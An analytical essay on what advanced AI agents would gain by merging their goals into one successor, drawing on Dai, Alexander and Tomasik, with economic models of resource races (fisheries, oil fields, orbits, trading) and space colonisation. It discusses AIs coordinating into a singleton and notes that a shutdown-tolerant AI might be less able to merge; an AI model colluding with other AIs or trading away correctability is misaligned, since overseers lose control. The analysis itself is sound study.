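# What advanced agents would gain from merging, apart from avoiding conflict

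## What merging is, and why conflict is usually given as the reason for it

Two agents merge when they create a single agent that pursues a weighted combination of their goals, and give it their resources and information. The idea comes from discussions of what very capable AI systems with different goals might do once they meet. When companies merge, the people in them keep the goals they had before, but an AI system could in principle write its own successor and give it whatever goals the parties agree on.

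Most accounts say such agents would merge mainly to avoid war. If that were the only reason, agents would have little cause to merge in a world where attack is hopeless. The question here is whether they would have other reasons. To isolate that question, we assume throughout that each agent can keep what it already holds safe from attack without spending any resources on defense.

### A third agent with both sets of goals

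In July 2008 the computer engineer Wei Dai sent *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) to SL4, an email list about the future of machine intelligence. The message starts with ordinary companies. Two corporations that want to cooperate can trade or merge, and both options have running costs. Firms that trade have to bargain and enforce their contracts, and they miss good deals because one side knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but brings agency costs, the losses owners bear because the managers and staff who act for them have interests of their own.

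Dai's suggestion was that two AIs face the same choice at very different prices. Merging, for them, would go roughly like this:

1. They agree on a combined utility function. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers, and an agent that maximises expected utility takes whichever action has the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. If the two functions are U_A and U_B, the combined one is U = w·U_A + (1 − w)·U_B, where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. Dai left open how the two would choose w, but presumably they would bargain over it.
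2. They build a third AI that maximises U, and each of them verifies during construction that it really does.
3. They transfer all their information and physical assets to the third AI.

The saving comes from the second step. A company has to watch its staff for as long as it exists, but the third AI has no interests except those its makers gave it, so the original AIs need to check it only once. Dai thought this check much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running (presumably because both parties can watch the construction from the start). AIs that traded instead would have to keep bargaining and enforcing their agreements. Dai wrote that, if the analysis was correct, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent with no rivals.

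For minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves, he proposed that every member of the group rewrite itself to maximise the common function, while a trusted third party verifies that they all did it. He noticed that this might stall when only two groups are left, since there would be no third party.

The discussion so far compares kinds of losses but doesn't estimate their size. Maximizing a weighted average of the two agents' utilities can also leave one of them with nothing it values. Suppose U_A counts paperclips, U_B counts staples, and a ton of steel makes equally many of either. With w = 0.6, the merged agent gets 0.6 for each paperclip and 0.4 for each staple, so it uses all the steel for paperclips. The staple AI would get no staples despite its 40% weight, so it would not have agreed to merge.

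Less than two months later, Dai (2008) gave a sharper version of the problem in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. Dai imagined a paperclip AI and a staple AI, each of which gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise, so they cannot both succeed. A merged agent that maximises the sum of the two functions will pursue whichever goal has the better chance, even if it is only slightly better. The AI with the worse chance knows this beforehand and will refuse to merge. Both would accept something close to a coin toss between the two goals. But a standard expected utility maximiser can never value a toss between two outcomes above the better of the two, so it has no reason of its own to toss the coin. Dai concluded that two agents who are rational by the standard definition may be able to agree only on a successor that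 is "irrational" by the same definition.

So "weighted combination of their goals" has to be read loosely. It covers a plain weighted sum, but also a successor programmed to toss a coin or to divide its output in a fixed proportion.

### Settling instead of fighting

The best-known version of the idea came ten years later. In *The Hour I First Believed*, a half-serious blog post published on April Fools' Day, Alexander (2018) described a "values handshake", in which powerful agents with different goals adopt a compromise goal instead of fighting. In his example, humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one whose goal is thumbtacks, and the two AIs adopt a compromise between those goals.

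Alexander gave four reasons for the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI not to fight. Either might lose and be destroyed. Both would spend resources on weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might be left so weak that a third party could destroy it. And nobody knows what a losing superintelligence might do out of spite, which could even include destroying the universe. He added that agents with superhuman powers of prediction might both know beforehand who would win, so they would have no need to fight. If both agree that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning, both can rewrite themselves as an agreed successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

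Suppose, for illustration, that 100 star systems are at stake and a war would ruin 20 of them. The paperclip AI can then expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 systems from fighting, and the thumbtack AI can expect 0.4 × 80 = 32. If they divide everything 60–40 without a fight, they get 60 and 40. Any division that leaves the paperclip AI with between 48 and 68 systems is better than war for both, and that range is 20 systems wide because the war would destroy 20. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, credits the political scientist James Fearon with the same result for states, that two states with perfect information should always prefer a negotiated division, at roughly the odds that each would win, to fighting for the same thing.

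Wars happen anyway, and Tomasik's guesses about why include disagreement about the odds and each side's incentive to deceive the other about its strength. Good prediction would help with the disagreement. It is less clear that advanced agents would overcome the deception, since they may be better at both deceiving and detecting lies.

Nothing so far requires a merger, since the paperclip AI could sign a peace treaty and take its 60 systems. The advantage of a merger over a treaty, as a way of making peace, is that it leaves no separate party who could break the agreement. Under a treaty, the border between two armed powers has to hold for as long as both exist, and each has to wonder whether it will.

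Alexander gave two reasons to prefer a merger to a treaty that splits the universe in half. The first is that a merged agent can present a completely unified front to a third party, which is again about security. The second is that if some resources suit paperclips and others suit thumbtacks, the merged agent can put each to its best use without trading. This advantage would exist even if neither AI could harm the other.

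Avoiding war became the usual reason given for merging. Much of this discussion takes place on LessWrong, where the reference entry *Values handshakes* consists of Alexander's passage and a one-line introduction, so a reader who looks the term up learns it as an alternative to war. Tomasik had also compared compromise with a winner-takes-all fight, though he wrote about bargains in general, not merging agents.

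Dai's argument is only partly about conflict. His 2019 forum post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* responds to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that people should care less about future robots' values than about whether the robots obey the law, because the laws that keep the peace among robots would also protect human property. Dai replied that AIs able to merge their utility functions would have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves. He also thought the ability to coordinate with other AIs would probably be an important part of an AI's competitiveness, so a safety method that rules out merging would make an AI less competitive. For example, an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it could apparently not merge with an AI that does not.

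The original message of July 2008 opens with corporations that want to cooperate for mutual gain, and the reason it gives for a society of AIs to merge is "in order to maximize gains from cooperation". Avoiding a war is one such gain, but the message does not mention war.

Even Tomasik's main example does not depend on war being destructive. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, and each side has a 50% chance of winning control of the future. Total victory is worth 100 to either side and defeat is worth 0, so a fight is worth 50 to each, without counting any battle damage. Tomasik then supposes a deal in which the welfarists remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals do not depend on, and keep copies of everything to preserve diversity. He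 values this at about 60 for each side, guaranteed. Each side gains about 10 points because the two care most about different things.

### When attack does not pay

Defence dominance means that holding a possession takes far fewer resources than seizing it, so attacking is not worthwhile. Writers on military strategy usually express this balance as a ratio. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, a blog essay on AI and biotechnology risk, defines the ratio as what an attacker must spend on an attack divided by what the defender must spend to protect against it. If invading a mountainous country costs three times as much as defending it, the ratio is 3:1 and favours defence. Attacks become less likely as the ratio rises.

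A simple model shows how this affects the conflict argument. Suppose two agents each hold property worth V, and an attacker must spend r times as much as the defender to win. A defender who spends V/r makes attack pointless, because winning would cost the attacker V, so neither side attacks. If the agents merge, they no longer need to guard against each other and they save that spending, which is 1/r of everything they own. With r = 3 they save a third of their wealth, which is a very good reason to merge. With r = 100 they save 1%. The model assumes that the property is worth as much to the thief as to its owner and survives the theft intact, so real cases will differ, but the saving should still shrink as r grows. Alexander's other costs, defeat and ruinous victory, shrink too, because both require somebody to start a war.

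His fourth cost, scorched earth, fits less well. A weapon that wrecks a galaxy without capturing it could take few resources even where conquest is hopeless, and its owner could use it for blackmail. The assumption that existing holdings are safe from attack excludes this possibility, but in some worlds that assumption will be false.

Defence dominance, in the sense needed here, is also a demanding condition. It requires that no agent would gain by attacking any other, whatever part of the other's holdings it tried to take. The Course Correct points out that there is no single balance between offence and defence. In its example, the invader of a mountainous country faces a ratio of 3:1 if it wants half the territory, but only 1:1 if it wants all of it, because the defenders have too few people to cover the whole country. Against a more exposed neighbour the ratio is 1:2. If the mountainous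 country can strike back with one sixth of the resources the plains country would need to stop it, both have reason to prefer offence to defence, even though the mountains are easy to hold.

Some people think that something like this could come about, above all in space. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, raises the possibility that star systems are strongly defence-dominant. If so, whoever holds them at the start could in principle hold them indefinitely. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) discusses a perpetual balance of power. Neither essay claims that space will certainly turn out this way.

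The inference to test starts from the premise that agents merge to avoid the losses from conflict. Under defence dominance those losses are close to zero, and merging has some drawbacks of its own, so agents in a defence-dominant world would stay separate. This conclusion follows if avoiding those losses is the only motive for merging, but Dai's general "gains from cooperation" and Alexander's remark about putting each resource to its best use both point to other motives.

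### Three outcomes to compare

It is tempting to add up everything two agents could gain by cooperating and call the total the case for merging. That would give merging far too much credit. Three outcomes need to be kept apart:

- The separate outcome, S, is what the agents get when each acts for itself and no agreement can be enforced.
- The contract outcome, C, is what they get when they stay separate but can make and enforce agreements.
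- The merged outcome, M, is what they get when a single agent controls everything they held.

The total gain is M − S = (C − S) + (M − C). The first part, C − S, comes from agreement, and any agents who can bind themselves will get it without merging. Only the second part, M − C, comes from merging.

Dai's paperclip and staple AIs each need 60% of the universe to succeed. If each had a perfectly secure half, with no prospect of war, both would score 0, an outcome Dai lists alongside a destructive war among the ways both can lose. If they then signed an enforceable contract to toss a coin, with the loser handing over a tenth of the universe, each would have a 50% chance of success, worth 0.5. A merged agent programmed to toss the same coin would also give each of them 0.5. Cooperation is therefore worth a great deal here even with no risk of war, but merging adds nothing beyond what the contract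 achieves.

M can even be lower than C. In Dai's second example, two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. Each try costs $1, which would otherwise buy 2 units of utility, and each AI values the contents at 3 units. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind because they have different prior beliefs. On its own, each AI would try its guess and expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units. A merged agent that averages their beliefs gives each guess a probability of 45%, expects only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 units from trying it, and spends the money elsewhere for 2 units. Each AI therefore expects to lose 0.7 units by merging, so both refuse.

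If agreements took no resources to make or enforce and could cover every contingency, C would never fall short of M, because separate agents could agree to do whatever the merged agent would have done. Any advantage of merging must therefore come from the ways real agreements fall short of this, and Dai's list of the inefficiencies of trading (bargaining, enforcement, and deals missed because one side knows more) is a reasonable place to start.

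It is uncertain how far contracts between very advanced agents would fall short of merging, but they might be enough to avoid war. Forethought describes treaties enforced by artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across the board. Two countries would align all their military and law-enforcement AIs with the text of the treaty, and each would inspect the other's systems to verify this, which would require a far better understanding of neural networks than anyone has today. Such a treaty could spare both countries the losses from war or economic conflict while each kept its own government and goals. If it works, avoiding conflict, the usual reason given for merging, is mostly a reason to make enforceable agreements.

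The next sections cover the gains that remain when nobody can profitably attack, starting with races for things that nobody owns yet. They first measure the whole gain, M − S, and then examine which part of it requires a merger.

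## Races for resources that nobody owns

Perfect defence protects only what an agent already holds. Agents that could never rob each other can still use up a large part of their own wealth racing to claim resources that nobody owns yet, such as a star system or an oil deposit.

Strong defence may even make these races fiercer. If the first agent to settle a star system can hold it permanently, arriving first is worth more than if a latecomer could take the system by force, so agents have reason to spend more on being first.

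### Two owners and one free galaxy

Dai has illustrated the problem with a small model. Two players, A and B, each own half of Galaxy 1, which is worth 0.5 units to its owner. Galaxy 2 is empty and worth 1 unit. Each player uses up an amount c of its own half on colonisation, and its share of Galaxy 2 equals its share of the total effort. A therefore ends up with

U_A = (0.5 − c_A) + c_A/(c_A + c_B),

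where the first term is what A has left at home and the second is what it wins abroad.

An extra unit of effort costs A one unit at home and raises its share of Galaxy 2 at the rate c_B/(c_A + c_B)². A keeps spending until the two are equal, which happens when c_B = (c_A + c_B)². B faces the same problem, so both spend the same amount c, and the condition becomes c = 4c², or c = 0.25. Each player burns half of what it owned, they split Galaxy 2 evenly, and each ends with 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. If they had agreed on the even split beforehand and sent only token expeditions, each would have ended with 1. (A real expedition would take some resources even without a rival, which the model ignores.)

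A promise to hold back would be unstable, because each player gains by breaking it if the other keeps it. Suppose each promises to spend only 0.1, which would leave both with 0.9. If B keeps the promise, A does best by spending about 0.22. A then gets 68% of Galaxy 2 and ends with 0.97, while B ends with 0.72. B can work this out as well as A can. The only stable outcome is for each to spend 0.25, since neither can then gain by changing its spending alone.

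So each player gets 0.75 if they stay separate and 1 if they merge. But each also gets 1 under a contract, provided each can be sure that the other will keep to the agreed split. Dai's model shows that ending a race can be worth a lot, but by itself it gives no reason to prefer a merger to a contract.

### How much a race burns

The same calculation works for n agents racing for a prize worth V. Each adds effort until another unit would bring it no more than one unit of prize. When all n spend the same amount c, that condition is V(n − 1)/(n²c) = 1, so each spends V(n − 1)/n². Together they burn (n − 1)/n of the prize. For a prize worth 1 unit:

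| Racers | Each spends | Share of the prize burned | Each gains after costs | Each would gain from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 90% | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

With n racers, each would gain n times as much from an even split without a race as from racing. The gain from cooperation therefore grows quickly with the number of parties. However, agreement also becomes harder with more parties, and a merger of only some racers may not benefit even its own members.

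The table relies on Dai's rule that a player's share of the prize equals its share of the effort. Real races may reward extra effort much more or much less than that. One way to allow for this is to raise each player's effort to a power r before working out the shares, so that A gets c_A^r/(c_A^r + c_B^r). The spending in the table is then multiplied by r. With r = 0.1, a player who spends twice as much as its rival gets only 52% of Galaxy 2, and the race uses up resources worth 5% of the prize. With r = 1, Dai's case, that player gets 67% and the race uses up half the prize's value. With r = 2, it gets 80% and the race uses up the prize's full value. Both players spend everything they had in Galaxy 1 and end with 0.5 each, the same as they would have had without Galaxy 2. Above r = 2 the formula stops working, because a player would do better not to compete than to spend that much.

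How much advanced agents would lose by racing probably depends mainly on how much more an enormous expedition can claim than a modest one. If the difference is small, they would lose little. Whether it is small in space depends on the physics of travelling between stars.

The waste also depends on how much is still unowned. If Galaxy 2 were worth only 0.01, Dai's players would burn half of that between them, about half a percent of everything there is. As Galaxy 2 becomes more valuable they burn more, until at a value of 2 each burns its entire half of Galaxy 1, and together they lose a third of all the wealth in the model. They then have nothing more to burn, so if Galaxy 2 were worth 10, they would still burn only 1 unit, or 9% of the total of 11. But that cap exists only because the model has a single round. If players can use what they win early for their next expedition, the cap rises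 with each round, and they could burn much more. Once every star system has an owner, there is nothing left to race for, so agreeing not to race gains the players nothing.

### A stock that regrows

Galaxy 2 in Dai's model stays intact until somebody claims it. Other resources shrink when agents race for them, and a smaller stock then grows back more slowly. *The Great Fish War*, by the economists Levhari and Mirman (1980), gives the standard model of this. They wrote it when international conflicts over fishing rights were frequent.

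Two countries fish the same sea. At the start of a season the stock is x, and the countries catch c₁ and c₂. The remaining stock, y = x − c₁ − c₂, grows to y^α by the next season, where α lies between 0 and 1. In these units, an unfished stock settles at 1. Each country values a catch of c at log c, so doubling the catch always brings the same improvement. It counts next season's benefits at β times this season's, with β slightly below 1. Each country takes the other's behaviour into account, but reacts only to the current stock, not to what the other did in the past.

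A country deciding how many fish to leave in the sea weighs the value of a larger future stock against the value of fish caught today. A stock 1% larger allows a 1% larger catch now, about α% more next season, α²% more the season after that, and so on. With a discount factor of β, the total value of that extra 1% is proportional to 1 + αβ + (αβ)² + …, which equals 1/(1 − αβ). The country therefore keeps fishing until the stock left in the sea is αβ/(1 − αβ) times its own catch.

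A single owner's catch is the whole catch, so under the rule it leaves a share αβ of the stock to regrow. Two rivals each follow the same rule, but each one's catch is only half of the total, so half as many fish are left for each fish caught. The share left to regrow falls to αβ/(2 − αβ). Each rival leaves too few fish because the other will catch some of them.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.95, a single owner leaves 47.5% of the stock each season and two rivals leave 31%. For this α, the stock eventually settles at the same number as the share left, so it falls from about 0.475 to 0.31 when rivals take over from a single owner. The rivals catch more than the owner would have in the first two seasons and less in every season after that. Starting from the same stock, joint management is worth as much to each country as a catch 12% larger in every season than they would get as rivals.

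This loss is milder than the one Dai's players suffer, but it grows quickly with the number of countries. The later paper *Fish Wars* extends the model to n countries and to coalitions among them. When n countries act separately, the share of the stock left to regrow is αβ/(n − (n − 1)αβ), or about 8% for ten countries. In that case, joint management would be worth as much to each country as nearly tripling its catch.

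Patience alone would not help advanced agents much here. Even with β practically equal to 1, the two rivals leave a third of the stock where a single owner would leave half. Memory could help. Levhari and Mirman's countries ignore past behaviour, so neither can punish the other for overfishing. *The Great Fish War* (1982), a working paper subtitled *A Cooperative Solution*, studies whether a credible threat of retaliation could enforce restraint, and Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, gives conditions under which strategies that depend on history lead to an efficient result. With the numbers above, the conditions are easy to meet. Suppose both countries fish at the jointly best rate, and both go back to rivalry for good if either cheats. A country that cheats gains about 0.11 units of utility, after allowing for the smaller stock it leaves behind, and loses about 2.1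 units from the return to rivalry. Two patient countries that can count each other's catch might therefore need neither a merger nor an enforceable contract.

### Oil fields

Oil is the best-documented real case. In the United States, landowners usually own the minerals under their land, but oil flows underground, and under the "rule of capture" it belongs to whoever pumps it out. Several firms often hold leases above the same field, so each can drain its neighbours' oil without trespassing, using wells on the land it leases.

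Each firm therefore drills many wells and pumps fast. This lowers the pressure underground, so the natural gas dissolved in the oil comes out and the oil becomes thicker and harder to move. Much of it stays in the rock for good, and the firms have to pay for pumping out the rest. The remedy is unitization, in which one operator runs the whole field for the highest total profit and the firms divide the proceeds by an agreed formula.

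*The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) gives estimates of the waste, collected from trade journals and company files. On the Slaughter field in west Texas, the firms failed to agree on a single unit and formed 28 instead. To stop oil from moving across the boundaries, they spent about $156 million on some 427 water injection wells that production did not require. The American Petroleum Institute estimated that by 1937 unnecessary wells on the East Texas field alone had cost more than $200 million.

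The estimates of lost oil vary a lot more. One trade journal estimated that early unitization would raise recovery from fields with dissolved gas to between two and five times what competing firms would get. Another put recovery at 44% of the original oil in fully unitized fields and 39% in partly unitized ones. Because the second comparison uses partly unitized fields as its baseline, it should understate how much oil unitization saves compared with no unitization at all. Both are industry estimates, and nobody ran the same field both ways.

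Libecap and Wiggins compared how often firms managed to unitize in Wyoming, Oklahoma and Texas from 1948 to 1975, using the share of each state's output that came from fields run as one unit. That share rose from 58% to 82% in Wyoming, from 9% to 38% in Oklahoma, and from zero to 20% in Texas. Different rules seem to explain much of the gap between the states. Wyoming's oil land is largely federal, and federal policy encouraged firms to form a unit before anybody had found oil. Oklahoma allowed firms to unitize only after they had developed a field, but once holders of 63% of the acreage agreed, the state could force the others to join. Texas also required a developed field, and required everyone to agree.

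After adjusting for the fields' depletion and average size, Libecap and Wiggins estimated that Wyoming's rules raised the unitized share in 1975 by 59 percentage points over Texas, and Oklahoma's by 14. With only three states, a regression can't fully separate the effect of the rules from other differences between Wyoming and Texas. But they also found that on older federal fields, where firms had drilled before trying to unitize, the talks dragged on and often failed, as they did in Oklahoma and Texas, which is good evidence that the timing of the talks mattered.

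### Orbits and stock exchanges

Nobody owns the space a satellite flies through. Each new satellite raises the risk of collision for the others, but its operator has no reason to count that risk when deciding whether to launch. In *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry*, Rao, Burgess and Kaffine (2020) combined the physics of satellites and debris in low orbit with the economics of launching in one model. They fitted it to data on collision risk, debris and satellites up to 2017, and compared the industry's long-run value with and without a yearly fee on each satellite.

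The industry is worth around $600 billion in 2040 without the fee and around $3 trillion with the best fee, so crowding destroys about four fifths of the possible value. The best fee starts at roughly $14,900 per satellite per year in 2020 and reaches about $235,000 in 2040. Rao and colleagues describe their projections as order-of-magnitude approximations. They varied the parameters 250 times, and in 95% of the runs the fee multiplied the industry's value by 4.2 to 6.5, but this tests the model's calibration, not its structure.

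They find that removing half of all orbital debris every year, for free, would recover at most 9.5% of the lost value and could make matters slightly worse. Better technology for dealing with the damage doesn't end the race while anyone can join it, because safer orbits attract more launches, and firms keep launching until the risk is back where it was.

Traders on stock exchanges race to trade at out-of-date prices. When the price of an index future jumps in Chicago, offers to buy and sell related shares elsewhere are briefly out of date, and the trader whose order arrives first makes the profit. Ordinary market data don't show these races because they leave out the orders that arrived too late. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) therefore used the London Stock Exchange's full record of messages, including the failed ones, for 43 trading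 days in 2015.

Aquilina and colleagues found about 537 races a day for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. Most often the winner beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about 22% of the trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of them. A typical race was worth about £2, but assuming that other exchanges resemble London's, the researchers estimate that the prizes add up to around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how one defines a race.

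The $5 billion is the size of the prize, and the study did not measure how much of it the firms spend trying to win. They build microwave links and lay undersea cables to save fractions of a millisecond, and since a tiny lead takes the whole prize, theory suggests that they would spend most of it on the race. Investors lose too, because anyone who posts an offer to trade risks a faster firm accepting it after it goes out of date, and charges more to make up for this. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%, as measured by the gap between buying and selling prices.

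### Contract, price or single owner

Ending the trading race doesn't require a merger. Exchanges currently process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. If an exchange instead collected orders over a short interval and matched them together, being a few microseconds faster would no longer give a trader any advantage. In terms of Dai's model, this would set r close to zero. The exchange controls the rules, so it could make this change if it wanted to. Aquilina and colleagues note that the firms now winning the races have a strong incentive to keep the current rules.

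Rao and colleagues propose a fee for using orbits. They argue that each country could collect it from its own operators and keep the money, as long as all countries charged the same amount. They point to a similar arrangement for tuna, in which the parties to the Nauru Agreement each lease out fishing rights in their own waters, with a common minimum price. So several owners can limit a race for fish without merging.

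Such an agreement works better if it also settles who gets what. Some fisheries limited only the total catch, and crews raced to land as much as they could before the limit was reached. Individual quotas that fishers can trade have worked better. Two advanced agents that agreed to leave half of all stars untouched, but not on how to divide the rest, would have a similar race for the remaining stars.

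Oil comes closest to needing a single owner. In *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool*, Libecap and Wiggins (1984) found that firms generally failed to agree either to consolidate their leases or to unitize (have one operator run the whole field), and that output quotas became the dominant solution. Quotas slowed the pumping but did not put the wells in the right places. That requires one operator to control the whole field, because the best place for a well depends on the pressure everywhere else. Even when firms unitize, they merge only the field and remain separate companies with other business.

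Oil firms often failed to agree despite having much to gain, and Wiggins and Libecap (1985), in *Oil field unitization*, traced most of the failures to disagreement about what each lease was worth. The firms had to fix their shares permanently, and each knew more about its own land than the others did. On the Prentice field in west Texas, engineers' estimates of how porous the rock was differed by 60 to 100%, which helped delay agreement for nine years. Small firms with very productive leases had the most to gain by waiting. Before anyone had drilled, these disputes didn't arise, because nobody knew where the oil was and firms could divide the proceeds by acreage.

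Not everyone thinks the hold-outs were mistaken. Mohan and Goorha (2011), in *Competition and Unitization in Oil Extraction*, argue that unitization does not always beat competition, because the contract cannot provide for everything and owners who must agree on decisions can block each other. Smith and Libecap (2001), in *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool*, say that voluntary unitization may also fail in fields that hold two substances, such as oil and gas. Presumably an owner above the gas wants the field run differently from an owner above the oil, so they disagree about the plan as well as the shares, which makes their position closer to that of agents with different goals.

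These failures count against mergers as well as contracts. Merging agents must also agree permanently on the weight w that each one's goals receive, and an agent that believes it would do well in the race will ask for a larger weight. In Dai's model, each player would accept any split of Galaxy 2 that gives it at least 25%, because racing is worth no more than that to it. Suppose A cares twice as much about Galaxy 2 as B does, relative to the home resources each burns. A would use more resources in a race and win two thirds of the galaxy, so it would refuse any deal that gave it less than 44%, while B would settle for 11%. Dai has made a similar point about threats. The cautious party can end up with less even when everyone negotiates and nobody wastes anything. Agents would therefore do well to agree early, before they know who would win.

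Once A and B have agreed, either could still cheat, and a race for a galaxy is harder to police than a fishery. If both have promised to send only token expeditions, then under Dai's rule a slightly larger secret one takes most of the prize. Overfishing can bring retaliation next season, but when holdings are perfectly safe from attack, B cannot take Galaxy 2 back from A, and there may be no other galaxy within reach to race for next. A contract would therefore have to prevent the launch, either by inspection or by collateral that A forfeits if it cheats. If A and B have merged, neither is left to launch in secret, and this is probably the best reason to merge over a race of this kind instead of signing an agreement about it.

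## How much a race to settle space would burn

Space contains by far the most resources that nobody owns. If a race to settle it destroyed half of those resources, ending the race would be worth more to advanced agents than almost anything else they could do together. If it destroyed a billionth, agents with secure homes could race at hardly any loss, and they would need other reasons to merge. People who have studied the question hold views near both ends of that range, and they disagree mostly about physics.

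### Hanson's wildfire

Hanson wrote *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) mainly to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, but his model applies to any settlers who spread without coordinating. In the model, space is nearly empty apart from scattered "oases", such as stars. A "seed" lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which after a while spends its resources on launching new seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first seed to land gets it.

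Some seeds break down or hit dust on the way. If a colony can launch N seeds, and must launch A of them on average for one to survive the trip, it delivers an average of G = N/A seeds to the next region. N is larger if the colony waits longer before launching, because it has gathered more resources. N is smaller if the seeds travel faster, because each one takes more resources to launch.

At the very front, nearly every oasis is empty. If colonies there have a G above 1, meaning that each has more than one surviving successor on average, however many seeds it launches, they have resources to spare. Some can then launch sooner, or launch fewer and faster seeds, and pull ahead. Their descendants become the new front, and this repeats until no colony can go faster without dying out, at G = 1. Hanson assumes that colonies differ in what they want and decide for themselves, so the colonies that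 care most about staying at the front come to hold it, and what the first settlers wanted matters little.

In this model, settlers who fall behind keep the same preferences, so they hurry after the front instead of building anything lasting where they are. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns up the kindling and passes over the big, slow-burning trunks.

Hanson's paper doesn't estimate how much of the cosmos would be lost, though its title may suggest that most of it would be. If anything, he expected a great deal to survive. One of the facts he wanted to explain was that so much lies unused. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars had found that local matter intercepts less than 1% of each star's light. His explanation is that collecting most of a star's light, or mining its mass, may take too long for settlers in a hurry.

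How much a race would burn depends on how much of the galaxy the racers could use as fuel. If they could use only starlight, as it shines, and the race for the Milky Way lasted the 100,000 years or so that light takes to cross it, a star like the Sun would give off less than a hundred-millionth of its mass-energy in that time. That is about one part in 50,000 of the light it has left to give. But if settlers could turn a whole star into launch energy within a few years, they could use nearly the whole galaxy as fuel.

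Selection also needs many generations. In *Space races*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg (2018) points out that settlers in Hanson's model move in short hops, which gives selection plenty of chances. But he and Stuart Armstrong had earlier worked out how a civilisation could use a small part of one solar system to send a self-replicating probe to every galaxy within reach. Each probe would then settle the stars of its galaxy, so settlement would take only a couple of generations.

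Machines can also preserve their goals better than animals can, because they can compare redundant copies of their instructions and correct errors. An agent's colonies could therefore keep the same goals for a very long time. Colonies with the same goals have no reason to race each other, so the only races left would be between the original rivals.

An agent that wants to use the stars can expand almost exactly as fast as one that only wants to spread, if it waits to use them until every reachable galaxy has an owner. The extra instructions would add very little mass to its probes. If they slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, the probes would be a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years. That lag would eventually matter if there were no limit to how far probes could go, but the expansion of the universe stops them from ever reaching anything more than about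 15 billion light years away. The agent must be very patient, because any colony that stops early to use its star will fall behind.

### The cost of going faster

Bringing a kilogram to speed v takes an energy of (γ − 1)c², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). As v approaches c, γ grows without limit, but the travel time hardly falls any further, because no probe can beat light. For a trip of 100,000 light years:

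| Speed, as a share of light speed | Kilograms of matter converted to energy, per kilogram of probe | Years on the way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 200,000 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 111,000 |
| 0.99 | 6.1 | 101,010 |
| 0.999 | 21.4 | 100,100 |
| 0.9999 | 69.7 | 100,010 |

Going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes 3.5 times as much energy and shortens the trip by about 1%. A probe that brakes with a rocket must also carry the fuel for it. By Sandberg's formula, even a perfect rocket, which turns its fuel entirely into light, needs a starting mass about 20 times its payload's to brake from γ = 10 (99.5% of light speed). Counting this fuel, the step from 99% to 99.9% takes about 11 times as much energy. With a fusion rocket, braking from 87% of light speed would take a starting mass about 64,000 times the payload's, though a probe might instead brake with a magnetic sail or let the expansion of the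 universe slow it down.

Dust and gas limit how fast a probe can travel. Sandberg treats a probe as lost when a collision's energy exceeds the energy holding the probe's material together. By that measure, a 30-gram probe made of something as strong as diamond could survive hitting a 2.5-microgram grain only below about 13% of light speed, while a one-ton probe could survive it at almost any speed. Nobody knows how common such large grains are. Gas is a more constant problem, because at these speeds it hits the probe like a beam of radiation. A metre-wide cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed. A long thin probe could go faster without getting that hot.

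Even a single owner with no rivals would have reasons to hurry. Distant galaxies are receding, and the distance probes can reach grows roughly in proportion to their speed if they stop now and then to accelerate again. Raising that speed from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light would therefore add almost 3% to the volume that settlers can ever reach, and the owner would probably consider that worth the extra resources. It might also worry about aliens. So a race wastes only the resources that racers use beyond what they would still use after a merger.

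The total is small in any case. Sandberg calculates that the mass-energy of one solar system could send about 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of probes, a fifth of the mass of the large asteroid Vesta, to each of the ten billion stars he counts in a galaxy, at 96% of light speed. Spread over all 10²² stars he counts in the reachable universe, it could still send more than 5,000 tons to each. Proposed payloads range from 500 tons to less than a millionth of a gram. He concludes that the resources spent on speed would be tiny compared with what the settlers could reach, and that his results do not support the view that settling space would waste a significant share of those resources.

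### More ships instead of more speed

These figures don't yet show that a race would use few resources. Arriving 1% sooner means little to a settler with no competitors, but when rivals race to a star, even a tiny lead wins the whole prize, as it does for the stock traders. Rivals might therefore use almost any amount of resources to get ahead, until both reach the speed at which their probes start to fall apart.

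Sandberg considers two groups racing from the same place. Like the agents here, they cannot profitably seize each other's star systems, in his case because an owner would destroy a system rather than surrender it. If each group can see what the other is doing, the richer one wins everything by sending probes of the same mass to the same stars and using its extra energy to make them faster. The poorer group has no reason to join a race it is certain to lose, so little is wasted. Any deal would also be very unequal, because the poorer group would accept almost anything and the richer one would gain little from one.

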